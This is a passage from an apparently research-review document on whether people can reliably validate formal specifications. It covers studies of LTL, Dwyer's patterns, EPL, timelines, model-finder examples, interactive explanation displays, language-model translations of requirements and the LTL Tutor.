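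Henkel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that HanforPL is understandable. They point out that the survey concentrated on difficult cases, and that industrial requirements mostly use the patterns people read well. This is convincing for "R holds" but less so for another pattern they call common, "if R holds, then S holds for at least T time units". That pattern averaged 69%, and three of its four diagrams scored below 65%. The four "becomes satisfied" questions don't explain the overall result either, since removing them would raise the average only from 76% to 80%. Real requirements also replace R and S with longer expressions, which the researchers expect to make them harder to understand.

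Some of the English sentences look easy to fix. The team proposes adding "persistently" where a fact must stay true and "immediately" where no delay is allowed. It has not yet tested the new sentences on readers, and it warns that too many such words could again make them hard to read.

### Are patterns easier than formulas?

Henkel's participants never saw the formulas, so their scores don't show whether the English was an improvement. Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun compared the two directly in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*. Their two experiments, with 216 participants in total, covered LTL, Dwyer's patterns and an event processing language (EPL), which programmers use to search streams of events. A rule in EPL begins with a provisional verdict and lists the sequences of events that change it. For instance, the rule "Activity 2 must not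 happen before activity 1" starts out satisfied, and a query marks it as violated if activity 2 comes first.

Participants saw a rule and a trace and judged whether a proposed verdict was right. They understood the patterns significantly better than EPL or LTL, and EPL better than LTL. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) add that response times differed significantly in most comparisons, and that beginners and more advanced students understood the rules about equally well.

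Czepa and colleagues then tested writing by randomly assigning 215 computing students at the University of Vienna to one of the three languages. The students had a week to prepare and up to 90 minutes to formalise five sets of rules about bank loans, hospital treatment and building work. They could consult their notes, and good work earned marks towards their course.

Three of the researchers independently graded each answer for syntax and for meaning. These are the results for the 207 students in the analysis. The last column gives the share of responses in which students agreed that their formalisation was correct:

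| Level and language | Students | Average score for meaning | Average time | Confident responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's, LTL | 49 | 28% | 43 minutes | 35% |
| Bachelor's, patterns | 47 | 50% | 49 minutes | 37% |
| Bachelor's, EPL | 49 | 38% | 45 minutes | 35% |
| Master's, LTL | 21 | 31% | 52 minutes | 46% |
| Master's, patterns | 17 | 47% | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Master's, EPL | 24 | 50% | 59 minutes | 44% |

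Among the bachelor's students, a randomly chosen pattern user would outscore a randomly chosen LTL user about 84% of the time. The master's students and the students who had worked in industry for at least a year did about equally well with patterns and EPL, and clearly worse with LTL. None of the differences in how long people took was significant.

Bachelor's students were significantly more confident with patterns than with LTL. Among master's students, confidence did not differ significantly between the languages, even though LTL users scored 16 points lower than pattern users. Students who struggled with LTL apparently did not realise how much worse they were doing.

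The advantage of patterns over LTL is large, but the experiment may exaggerate it. Two of the five tasks came from Elgammal and colleagues, who had built their own compliance language on Dwyer's patterns, so these tasks may suit patterns unusually well. The graders could also see which language each student had used. Half marks may not reflect the same level of understanding in each language, either. Even so, pattern users lost about half the marks for meaning.

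Patterns have one clear benefit, which is that specialists need to get a difficult formula right only once. Czepa and colleagues inadvertently show why this matters. As an example of a correct formula for "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", they give:

(¬activity2) U activity1

This is the weak-until mistake from Greenman and colleagues' catalogue. The formula is false in a run where neither activity occurs, even though nothing has gone wrong. A writer who chooses the template "activity 1 precedes activity 2" avoids the problem because the template produces a formula with W (weak until).

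### Choosing the right template

The writer still has to pick a pattern and a scope. Prospec, a tool from the University of Texas at El Paso, helps the writer choose them through a series of questions. In 2003 its developers compared it with the website for Dwyer's patterns. The participants were students, researchers and teachers at three universities, none with experience of either tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, each participant worked on ten English requirements, five with each tool.

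Gallegos and colleagues report that people chose more correct patterns and scopes, on average, with Prospec. The published counts combine the results for both tools. By the researchers' answer key, only about one in five of the 302 recorded choices had both the right pattern and the right scope, and nobody chose the expected combination for three of the ten requirements. This scoring may be too strict, because Mondragon and Salamah publish counterexamples only for popular wrong choices on five requirements, and some of the other choices may have been defensible.

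The popular mistakes follow the wording closely. One requirement was "A list shall remove all its elements before it can be deleted." Fifteen of 33 people chose the precedence pattern for the whole run, so that emptying the list has to precede deleting it. That sounds right, but it allows this trace:

{}, {empty}, {}, {deleted}

The program empties the list, adds something new and then deletes the list with the new element still in it. This satisfies the rule, because the program did empty the list before deleting it. The requirement needs the absence pattern, which says that the program never deletes the list while it contains anything. The word "before" indicates precedence, and nothing in the sentence indicates absence.

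A requirement about trains led to a more dangerous mistake. After a train applies maximum braking and until it stops, it must not enter a closed gate and must keep its distance from the train in front. Fourteen people chose universality with the scope "between braking and stopping", and only three chose the correct scope, "after braking until stopping". The two scopes mean much the same in everyday English, but in Dwyer's system "between" applies only if the second event happens. If the brakes fail and the train never stops, the "between" rule does not forbid it from entering a closed gate.

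A well-chosen template can also go wrong when the writer fills it in. Gallegos and colleagues describe a delete button that a program may enable only after an administrator has logged in and then opened the main window. The writer chooses a template under which something must happen before the button is enabled. For the "something", the writer inserts a formula for "login, and later the window opens". The resulting formula accepts this trace:

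{login}, {button}, {window}

The button comes on too early because the template keeps it off only until the inserted formula becomes true. The formula becomes true at login, the first state of the sequence, rather than when the window opens. Later versions of Prospec use special templates for such sequences and show sample traces that the finished formula accepts or rejects.

### Free English from language models

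Language models can explain any formula in free-form English, including one that fits no template. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, six models translated requirements into LTL and wrote one or two paragraphs about each formula, matching phrases in the requirement to parts of the logic. The researchers, who had to judge 450 formulas, found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult ones. But they already knew LTL, and they did not test the explanations on the non-experts they were meant for.

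Such an explanation can show how the model interpreted an ambiguous requirement. It can also make a wrong formula look right. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula that amounts to:

G((auto ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X(override_permitted))

In words, if automatic selection is active and neither condition applies, the system permits an override in the next state. The formula doesn't restrict what happens when either condition applies, so it accepts a run in which the system permits an override throughout EMCON, which the requirement forbids. Across all six models, only 17% of single attempts got this requirement right. The errors often came from using "if-then" in the wrong direction.

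Now suppose the model explains its formula as "manual override is permitted except during EMCON and HERO". This is a natural English version of the intended formula, and it matches the requirement almost word for word. A reviewer who compares the explanation with the requirement will miss the error, because it is only in the formula. The risk is greatest when one model sees the requirement and writes both the formula and the explanation, since it can repeat the requirement instead of describing the formula.

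Breaking the explanation into smaller pieces may not help. The tool nl2spec pairs each fragment of a requirement with a fragment of the formula and lets the user correct each pair. This makes a missing condition easy to spot. But in the override example, every phrase has a counterpart in the logic, and the mistake is in how the arrow connects them. The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied missed faults of this kind when comparing a postcondition with its description clause by clause.

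The two closest tests on readers, both from 2026, used code rather than temporal logic. The verified notes in *Viverra* mostly helped readers, but the comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did not clearly help. No published experiment appears to have given people a temporal formula with a model's free translation into English and measured how often they noticed that the formula was wrong. A useful experiment would include some translations that repeat the requirement and others written by a model that has seen only the formula.

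### Familiar words and hidden meanings

English seems to help most when people struggle with the notation. Beginners, for example, can write "precedes" more reliably than they can write a formula with W. Rewording a rule helps less when people struggle to work out everything it allows. This is consistent with the robot experiment, in which an English format did not clearly improve people's verdicts.

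Familiar words can also hide the need for a definition. Someone who meets the symbol W for the first time knows to look it up, but few people would look up "becomes", "before" or "between", because they already know what these words mean in ordinary speech. A second reviewer isn't much help either with a phrase that more than four in five people misjudge.

Fixed templates at least let a team find and repair such problems. A misleading phrase affects every requirement that uses it, but the team can test the phrase on readers once and correct it everywhere. With free translation, a model may word the same formula differently each time, so the team learns little about the next translation from testing one.

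## Do diagrams, examples and interactive displays help?

Even a clear English sentence leaves the reader to work out which runs a rule allows. Some designers have tried to show those runs instead, with drawings, examples or displays that the reader can explore. Overseers need these aids to help them catch more wrong rules, but many studies have measured something easier, such as speed, preference or how well people answer questions about a correct specification.

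### Drawing a formula as a timeline

Engineers often sketch a timeline to explain what a system should do. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, in *What’s in a Name?*, describe ltl2timeline, a program that draws one from an LTL formula. It works in four steps:

1. Existing software converts the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the endless traces that satisfy it.
2. The program converts the automaton into a regular expression, a compact notation for sequences with choices and repetitions.
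3. It shortens the expression with fixed rules, such as dropping one of two identical alternatives.
4. It draws the result from left to right.

Each node in the drawing stands for one state and lists what must be true in it. An egg-shaped node can occur any finite number of times, including zero. Parallel lines show alternatives, and a grey box repeats forever.

Drawn this way, the parcel robot's faulty rule, (¬stairs) U deliver, would look roughly like this:

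start → [¬stairs, any number of times] → [deliver] → [anything, forever]

The last box exposes the loophole, because it places no restriction on the robot after the delivery.

Li and colleagues give an example with two attempts to state that p switches on and off at every step:

G((p ∧ X(¬p)) ∨ (¬p ∧ X(p)))

G((p ∧ X(¬p)) ∧ (¬p ∧ X(p)))

The formulas differ by one symbol. The first produces a timeline on which p alternates forever. The second requires p to be on and off at once, so no trace satisfies it, and it produces only the word "start".

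The program drew manageable timelines for 85 of 91 formulas, most of them from a benchmark collection and six from a NASA air traffic project. Li and colleagues measured only the drawings' size and whether the program finished in time, but they write that their evaluation "conclusively demonstrates" that the program provides helpful drawings. They did not test the timelines on people, and they call for a survey of engineers. They also drew each formula separately, so the timelines don't show how several formulas interact.

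Other tools are at a similar stage. *Linear Temporal Logic and Timeline Visualization* (Pohlen, 2021) proposes timelines that users can edit to change the formula. *Visualization of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Scott-Brown and Papachristodoulou) presents preliminary work on a visual editor. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz) demonstrates a web page where students type a formula and immediately see its automaton.

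### Tables and state diagrams

An older experiment did test displays on people, using specifications of aerospace systems. These specifications describe a state machine, which is a set of modes and the conditions for moving between them. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson recruited 12 graduate students, half from computer science and half from aeronautics. The sessions lasted 2.75 to 4 hours and covered six features of state-based specification languages.

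One part compared four ways to write the conditions under which an aircraft's flight computer changes its climb speed mode: English text, logical formulas, diagrams of logic gates, and AND/OR tables. Here is an extract from one of the tables, for the "Economy" mode:

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested climb speed mode is Economy | T | T |
| Flight phase is Takeoff | T | * |
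| Flight phase is Climb | * | T |

T means the condition must be true, and the star means it doesn't matter. The computer selects Economy if every entry in at least one column matches.

Nine of the 12 students ranked the tables as the most readable format, and seven ranked the logical formulas last. But the students answered questions about all four formats well, and their mistakes showed no clear pattern. The main exception was a task that involved editing the logical formulas, which four students got wrong, mostly by mismatching brackets. The experiment had only four questions per format, and different questions for each, so it could not have detected a modest difference in understanding. Decision trees, which many people also call readable, didn't clearly improve verdicts in the robot experiment either.

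The study also gives a reason not to rely on preferences. All 12 students said that a hierarchical specification was easier to read than a flat one. In a hierarchical specification, one arrow can apply to a whole group of states. For example, a traffic light may have a group called "On" that contains green, yellow and red, with a single "power off" arrow leading out of the group. Someone who looks only at the arrows that leave "green" will miss the "power off" arrow. Half the students misread the hierarchical specifications without realising it, but did not make the same errors with the flat versions.

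The result was similar for internal events, the signals that one part of a machine sends to trigger another. Seven students ranked the specification with these signals as more readable than the one without, but 11 of the 12 failed to edit it correctly.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Their questions covered only what a specification states or how to change it, not whether it was right for the aircraft.

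### Showing examples that a rule allows

Software can show a few of the cases a rule allows instead of drawing them all. A model finder is a program that searches for examples that satisfy a specification, or for counterexamples to a claim about it. It usually shows whichever example it finds first. Researchers have proposed more systematic choices, such as minimal examples, which contain no unnecessary facts.

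In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested these choices on about 60 students in a university logic course. The students had written a model of a program that frees computer memory. The program counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when its count reaches zero. If two cells refer to each other, neither count reaches zero, so the program never frees them. The students saw counterexamples with such loops and had to write a constraint that rules out loops of every size.

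| | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Ruled out all loops | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Wrote an irrelevant constraint | 1 | 8 |

Minimal examples did not clearly help. The smallest loop is a single cell that refers to itself, so the minimal examples drew students' attention to that case and away from longer loops. Maximal examples also contained longer loops, but the self-references still stood out in the drawings. Many students also said the selected examples were frustrating.

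The experiment can't show whether minimal examples are worse than arbitrary ones. So many students dropped out that the two groups' success rates are not comparable, and no group was assigned arbitrary examples from the start. In an earlier series of online studies, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016) found that minimal counterexamples helped in some specific cases and did harm in others.

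The simplest counterexample may suggest too narrow a repair to an overseer. If it shows a robot hitting a person in the first second, an engineer may add a rule that covers only the first second.

### Adding examples that a rule forbids

Examples of what a rule forbids may be more informative. For *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recruited 848 people online to work out hidden rules from examples. One set of rules was about a dinner party for imaginary creatures called blobs: exactly two blobs cook, each blob has at most one child, a cooking blob's child must also cook, and no blob is its own ancestor.

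In the standard version, participants saw 12 valid examples, one at a time. In another version, every third example was a labelled near miss, which broke exactly one rule. Three blobs might be cooking, for instance, with everything else in order. Participants then judged whether eight new examples were valid. These are the average scores on their first attempt, with roughly 30 people in each group:

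| Hidden rules | Valid examples only | With near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner party | 69% | 84% |
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

Only the improvement for the dinner party was significant (p = 0.001). Showing three or six valid examples at once made no clear difference.

Participants also saw eight statements in English and had to pick out the four that were among the hidden rules. Near misses had no significant effect on scores on this task, though they seem to have helped people sort examples, at least in one game.

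Six students who had used a model finder worked on similar problems while thinking aloud. When they saw a near miss, they guessed which rule it broke and checked the guess against the valid examples. This method works only if they think of the right rule. On a harder problem about the layout of a town, 29 online participants who saw near misses alongside valid examples scored 45% on their first attempt, about chance level.

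Dyer and colleagues never showed participants the specification, so their task differs from validation. In validation, an overseer usually has the specification and needs to notice where it departs from its purpose. A program can use the specification to label runs as allowed or forbidden, and the overseer can compare those labels with what they want.

### Runs at the edge of a rule

With so many possible runs, software has to choose which to show. Hurley and colleagues suggested runs that only just obey the rule, and signal temporal logic has a natural way to find them. STL robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. A positive margin means that the run obeys the rule, and a negative one that it breaks it. A program calculates the margin from the parts of the formula:

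| Part of the rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 6 | The gap minus 6 |
| not x | The margin of x with its sign reversed |
| x and y | The smaller of the two margins |
| x or y | The larger of the two margins |
| always x, within a time window | The smallest margin of x in the window |
| eventually x, within a time window | The largest margin of x in the window |

In the earlier STL example, the gaps at seconds 0 to 3 were 9, 7, 5 and 8 metres, so the margins for gap ≥ 6 are 3, 1, −1 and 2. The margin for the rule G[0,3](gap ≥ 6) is the smallest of these, −1, which means the robot broke the rule by one metre. G[0,1](gap ≥ 6) covers only seconds 0 and 1, so its margin is 1.

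A program could search for runs with a margin just above zero and show them to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds one dangerous, the rule is too loose. The reviewer could also check runs just below zero, since the rule is too strict if it forbids a harmless one.

This would expose some faults but miss others. Suppose the robot's journey lasts from second 0 to second 5, and it should stay at least 6 metres from people throughout. An engineer writes G[0,3](gap ≥ 6) by mistake. Here are three runs that obey the rule:

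| Run | Gap in metres, seconds 0 to 5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 3 |
| Comes as close as the rule allows | 9, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Approaches the person late | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2, 1 | 3 |

The second run is the edge case. It would help a reviewer notice a wrong distance, for example if 6 metres is too close. But the engineer's mistake is in the time window, and the run that reveals it has the same margin as the safest run.

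The third run would stand out if the margin measured how far a run can shift in time before the verdict changes, instead of measuring distance. If everything in that run happened one second earlier, the gap would be 2 metres at second 3 and the run would break the rule. The first two runs would still obey the rule after the same shift. A useful set of edge cases would therefore need to vary both the measurements and the timing.

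Neither margin helps with a hazard that the rule doesn't mention. If the formula doesn't refer to stairs, a run in which the robot falls down them is no closer to the edge than any other. The proposal needs testing on people, with reviewers judging the same rules alongside edge cases, ordinary runs or no runs. The near misses in Dyer and colleagues' study are related evidence, but they broke a rule rather than barely obeying it, and their benefit varied from game to game.

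### Checking an argument step by step

Interactive displays have had clearer success with mathematical reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to present a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom floor in square feet, given the number of 6-inch tiles along each side.

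The standard format was plain text. The other three put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and let the reader move through the steps with buttons. One presented the solution as short blocks of text, another as lines of a simple program, and the third as a graph in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

The researchers analysed the answers of 125 undergraduates, each randomly assigned to one format. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion.

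| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts, so the graph's lead may be due to chance. None was significantly faster than plain text in the direct comparisons.

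The verdicts alone are weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. A format could have raised the score just by making students more suspicious. The figures for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because most solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong.

The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are almost certainly copying errors. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures and still favour the interactive formats.

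The experiment also can't show that interaction caused the improvement. The plain-text group had neither the summary nor the colours, and either may have caused most of the difference. A static page with the same summary would have been a useful comparison.

The result may not carry over to rules. A reader can check each step of a mathematical solution against the problem and the earlier steps. Every part of the rule (¬stairs) U deliver looks reasonable, and the fault is a missing requirement. Missing steps were only one of the nine kinds of error that Zhou and colleagues used.

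### Asking about passages of a program

In verifiable literate programming, software decides which passages a person should check. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, designed the method for people who ask AI to write programs, including people who can't program. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes a program from the user's request.
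2. Software translates the program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules.
3. A language model matches parts of the request with parts of the English version and looks for differences.
4. The user answers questions about the passages that may be wrong, and the model repairs the program.
5. Automatic tools check the finished program against properties that the user has approved.

For example, a user may ask for two scores to be combined without saying how. If the program averages them, the user sees this in the English version and confirms or corrects it.

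The second step derives the English explanation from the code itself, because a free-form explanation may repeat the request and so hide an error in the code. A language model still words some parts, such as calls to existing software libraries, but fixed rules preserve the order of operations and the values that pass between them.

Yuan and colleagues first studied about 400 faults in programs written by two language models. They judged that more than 80% were visible in the English version. The largest group of these came from underspecified requests, which only the user can clarify.

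In the main results, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But in these experiments, a language model with access to a correct solution played the user. Real users often don't know what they want in such detail.

The study with real users had eight participants, half of them experienced programmers. They worked on eight tasks that the AI had failed on its first attempt, using this method and three others. Each method was used in only 16 attempts. On the longer tasks, the new method gave more correct programs than the faster methods and took less time than methods that were about as accurate. On short tasks, it slowed people down. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it.

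The results with people are promising, but they cannot show how often users approve a faulty program, because every task began with a faulty program and the study measured the outcome after repair. The number of questions could also be a problem. With GPT-5.4, the method generated about nine questions per task on general programming and 86 on complex finance tasks. Between a third and a half of the questions led to no change in the code. People who have to dismiss that many false alarms may start to approve passages without reading them. They may also overlook faults in passages that no question covers.

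### Choosing among several rules

Another proposal is to show people several rules and ask which is right, instead of asking whether one rule is right. A comparison can make a loophole visible. Consider two candidates for the parcel robot:

(¬stairs) U deliver

G(¬stairs) ∧ F(deliver)

As in Roy and Huang's learning program, software can find a run that satisfies only the first formula, such as a delivery followed by a fall down the stairs. The user only has to reject that run and doesn't need to understand either formula.

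*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* describes an approach in which a language model writes several formulas and the developer picks one with the help of explanations or timelines. GPT-5 mini's single attempts were right 63% of the time on average, but five attempts produced at least one right formula for 87% of the requirements. The researchers note that the developer would probably need some knowledge of temporal logic to choose, and they did not test this selection step with people.

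The method fails if every option is wrong. For the requirement about manual override, four of the six language models produced no correct formula in five attempts. People may also pick the best of the wrong options, so the list needs a "none of these" option.

An experiment by Danas and colleagues comes close to testing such a choice. A specification defined a cats' club as everyone connected to a cat called Kitty Bacon, which accidentally excluded Kitty Bacon himself. Students had to choose one of three repairs or leave the specification unchanged. One group of 28 saw the smallest set of statements that together made his membership impossible. Another group of 35 saw the statements that excluded him in one particular example.

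In the first group, 79% chose the right repair, compared with 66% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six people in the second group, but none in the first, chose a repair that would have changed a definition used elsewhere. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlighted statement made the first group think more broadly about the consequences.

Online workers did better with the narrower explanation, which covered one particular example. They read simpler rules in English and had to identify the one that forbade a given situation. On one set of rules, 54% of those who saw the narrower explanation succeeded, compared with 18% of those who saw the set of conflicting statements. On another set, the figures were 73% and 43%. But the narrower explanation for the first set highlighted only one rule, and 46% of the people who saw it still chose a different one.

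Most students could choose a sensible repair once they knew something was wrong. But no group judged the repairs one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing among options catches more errors than approving or rejecting a single rule.

### Preference, speed and detection

Of these formats, the interactive displays for mathematics have the best evidence of helping people find errors. Near misses improved judgments in one of three games. People preferred tables but were not clearly more accurate with them, and the hierarchical specifications that everyone preferred led half the readers to make errors.

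The successful displays gave people something specific to compare, such as a step and the numbers in the problem. For temporal rules, an equivalent display would show a run that the rule allows but that goes against its purpose. People can use ASQ-IT to request runs that test an idea, but they have to come up with the idea themselves. In the robot experiment, participants who drew their own paths often drew good ones and missed the bad ones. Timelines and edge cases could show people the runs they miss, so both are worth testing on rules with known faults.

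## Does expertise or training make people reliable readers?

An organisation can hire expert readers or train its staff instead of changing how a rule is displayed. But an "expert" may be someone who has taken a course in logic, used a formal language for years, or practised finding faults in rules. Researchers have some evidence on the effects of courses and years of use, mostly from tasks easier than validation, and almost none on the effects of practice at finding faults.

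### Courses in logic

The most encouraging results come from *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014), which tested 25 students in the last third of an optional university course on Z, the specification language that Vinter and colleagues also used. The students had about two months of training and no time pressure. Each of the 14 multiple-choice questions showed a small specification with some input data, and the students had to work out the result.

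| What the questions tested | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols of Z | 89% |
| "If-then" statements, overall | 79% |
| One "if-then" inside another | 66% |
| Operations that leave some cases open | 63% |

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that people can understand specifications after modest training, and that the earlier findings of Vinter and colleagues "do not necessarily hold". But their students scored about the same on single "if-then" statements (83% right) as Vinter's participants did on conditionals (about 85%), and Vinter's participants had on average 4.6 years of experience with Z. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but the two teams seem to disagree less about how well people do than about whether it is good enough.

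The 63% matters most for oversight. In most programming languages, a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it, but in Z, an operation that may change the system's state leaves every variable it doesn't mention free to take any value. If the specification of an operation that moves the parcel robot doesn't mention the warning lamp, the lamp may turn off during the move. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that their students read specifications as if they were programs. A reviewer who does this assumes a protection that the specification doesn't provide, like a reader who supplies a missing "always". Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise writers to define what an operation does in every case, a practice that made specifications much easier to understand.

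The study can't show how much the course contributed, because it tested nobody before the course or anyone who hadn't taken it. Siu and colleagues also object that the participants were all students in a formal methods class, and so hardly typical of the people who will oversee robots.

Logic courses may improve reasoning more broadly. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared a traditional undergraduate logic course with one based on a graphical program called Hyperproof. Students transferred skills from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems, and the best teaching method depended partly on the student's aptitudes. These results don't show that a course prepares someone to validate a rule about a robot.

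### Years of use

Vinter's work is the main evidence that long experience matters more than coursework. In Vinter and colleagues' experiment on conditionals, with 40 participants, years of using Z had a correlation of 0.41 with correct answers and accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores. People's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.45 and accounted for about 20%.

The comparison with coursework comes from Vinter's 1998 thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications*. As Siu and colleagues summarise it, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. But 110 of the 120 participants across Vinter's four studies had studied formal logic. The other ten are too few to show what difference a course makes, although Vinter could still compare kinds of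 training.

The benefit of experience may also level off early. For the question about whether a missile is at its target, Vinter and colleagues' statistical model gives these chances of failing to draw the right conclusion:

| Self-rated expertise in Z | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Novice | 21% |
| Proficient | 4.5% |
| Expert | 4.4% |

Nearly all the improvement comes between the novice and proficient levels. The estimate is imprecise, so proficient users and experts could still differ twofold in their odds of answering correctly. But the data show no evidence that an organisation gains much by replacing a competent user with a leading specialist, at least for short inferences of this kind.

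The correlations also do not prove that practice caused the improvement. People who find Z easy are probably more likely to keep using it, so the long-term users may have been better from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run an experiment that followed the same people for years.

Experience in a related job may not help. In Henkel and colleagues' survey of English sentence patterns, experience with logic was associated with higher scores, but experience in requirements engineering was not. In Kaufman and Murali's study, neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted how well programmers judged postconditions.

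### How the LTL Tutor works

Few organisations can wait years for their reviewers to gain experience. The LTL Tutor (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) is a free website for people who have already heard a lecture or two on LTL. It is meant to speed up learning by giving them practice on the mistakes they are most likely to make. Learners choose the formula that matches an English sentence, decide whether a trace satisfies a formula, or pick which of several traces does.

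The tutor works in a loop:

1. A program generates a random formula with at most four basic facts. It makes an operator more likely to appear if the learner seems to misunderstand it.
2. For a translation question, the tutor turns this formula into English with templates. The formula is the right answer.
3. The tutor changes the formula according to rules based on Greenman and colleagues' catalogue of misconceptions. Each change produces a wrong answer that someone with a particular misconception might choose.
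4. If the learner chooses a wrong answer, the tutor shows a trace on which it differs from the right one, and how the two formulas are related. For trace questions, the learner can also step through the trace and see which parts of the formula are true in each state.
5. The tutor adds the mistake to its record of the learner. Recent mistakes count more, so one made yesterday has twice the weight of one made two days ago. The totals give the relative likelihood of each misconception, which the tutor uses to generate the next set of questions.
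6. After at least five wrong answers, the learner also gets a short text about their most likely misconception. It describes the wrong idea, explains the correct meaning and gives an example.

In one of the paper's examples, the English sentence requires that each time the engine is on, the headlight is on at that moment or later. The right formula is:

G(engine → F(headlight))

The rules produce three wrong answers. For each, the last column gives a trace that separates it from the right answer, with the last state repeating forever:

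| Wrong answer | Misconception | A trace where the formulas differ |
|---|---|---|
| engine → F(headlight) | A formula applies throughout without G | {}, {engine}, {} satisfies only the wrong formula |
| G(engine → headlight) | A fact may come later without F | {engine}, {headlight}, {} satisfies only the right formula |
| F(engine → headlight) | Confusing "at some point" with "at every point" | {}, {engine}, {} satisfies only the wrong formula |

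Random changes would be less useful. For example, a program could replace the arrow with "and", but few learners would choose that answer, and a teacher couldn't tell why those few did.

One of the published rules is meant to catch people who think that x U y doesn't require y to happen, but it can't. It replaces x U y with (x U y) ∧ F(y), which is equivalent, so no trace satisfies one but not the other, and the second formula can't serve as a wrong answer. The gap is significant because half of the second-round class in the 2022 study had this misconception. Replacing U with weak until would produce a formula that does differ from x U y.

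Learners using the tutor also don't have to explain formulas in English, though that task is closer to what an overseer does. Prasad and colleagues left it out because software can't reliably mark free-form answers, and because people had done well at reading in the earlier studies.

### What the tutor's results measure

The 2025 paper reports how people used the tutor but doesn't test whether they learned from it. The 254 users answered 2,261 questions, or about nine each, and got 530 wrong, or about two each. The tutor shows text about a misconception, one of its main forms of help, only after five wrong answers, so at most 106 users can have used it long enough to see any.

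Besides the 29% of wrong answers that came from a missing "always", 24% came from assuming in other ways that a formula is stronger than it is. Over half the mistakes could therefore lead an overseer to believe a protection exists when it doesn't.

Prasad and colleagues addressed learning more directly in their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*. They modelled the chance of a right answer based on the student's identity, the formula's difficulty, and the number of questions the student had already answered. Identity and difficulty matter because better students may answer more questions and the tutor keeps changing what it asks.

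Any improvement in this model is measured only inside the tool, and it may come from users getting better at the question format or learning LTL from a course they are taking at the same time. To measure lasting improvement, researchers would need to randomly assign some learners to other practice and test everyone weeks later on new questions. Neither the paper nor the talk describes such a test.

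*Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions* describes a tutor for programming languages that, like the LTL Tutor, targets known misconceptions. In tests in several settings, the tutor "appears to improve understanding", which gives some reason for optimism about training. But an overseer who understands every operator may still fail to think of a dangerous run.

The 2026 talk also presents a method called PICK, which requires much less expertise from the user. A language model proposes several formulas for an English requirement, and the user chooses among them by labelling traces, as in Roy and Huang's learning program. If no formula fits the labels, the software reports a problem.

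In the talk's example, a red light should be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Two of the candidate formulas are:

red ∧ F(G(¬red))

(¬red) U (red ∧ X(G(¬red)))

The trace {red}, {red}, {} satisfies only the first formula, and the light is on twice. A user who rejects the trace eliminates that formula.

Prasad and colleagues tried the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier misconception studies as candidate formulas. People classified a median of 13 traces when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven and 8 when there were three. This is a manageable amount of work, but the figures don't measure how often people ended up with the right formula. The method also can't reveal a danger that all the candidates allow, because it only compares them with one another.

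### How specialists compare

People with training and experience still make many errors. The researchers tested in Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues' 2022 study misread 15% of formulas and made mistakes in 28% of the formulas they wrote, so a team that relied on one such reader would miss many faults.

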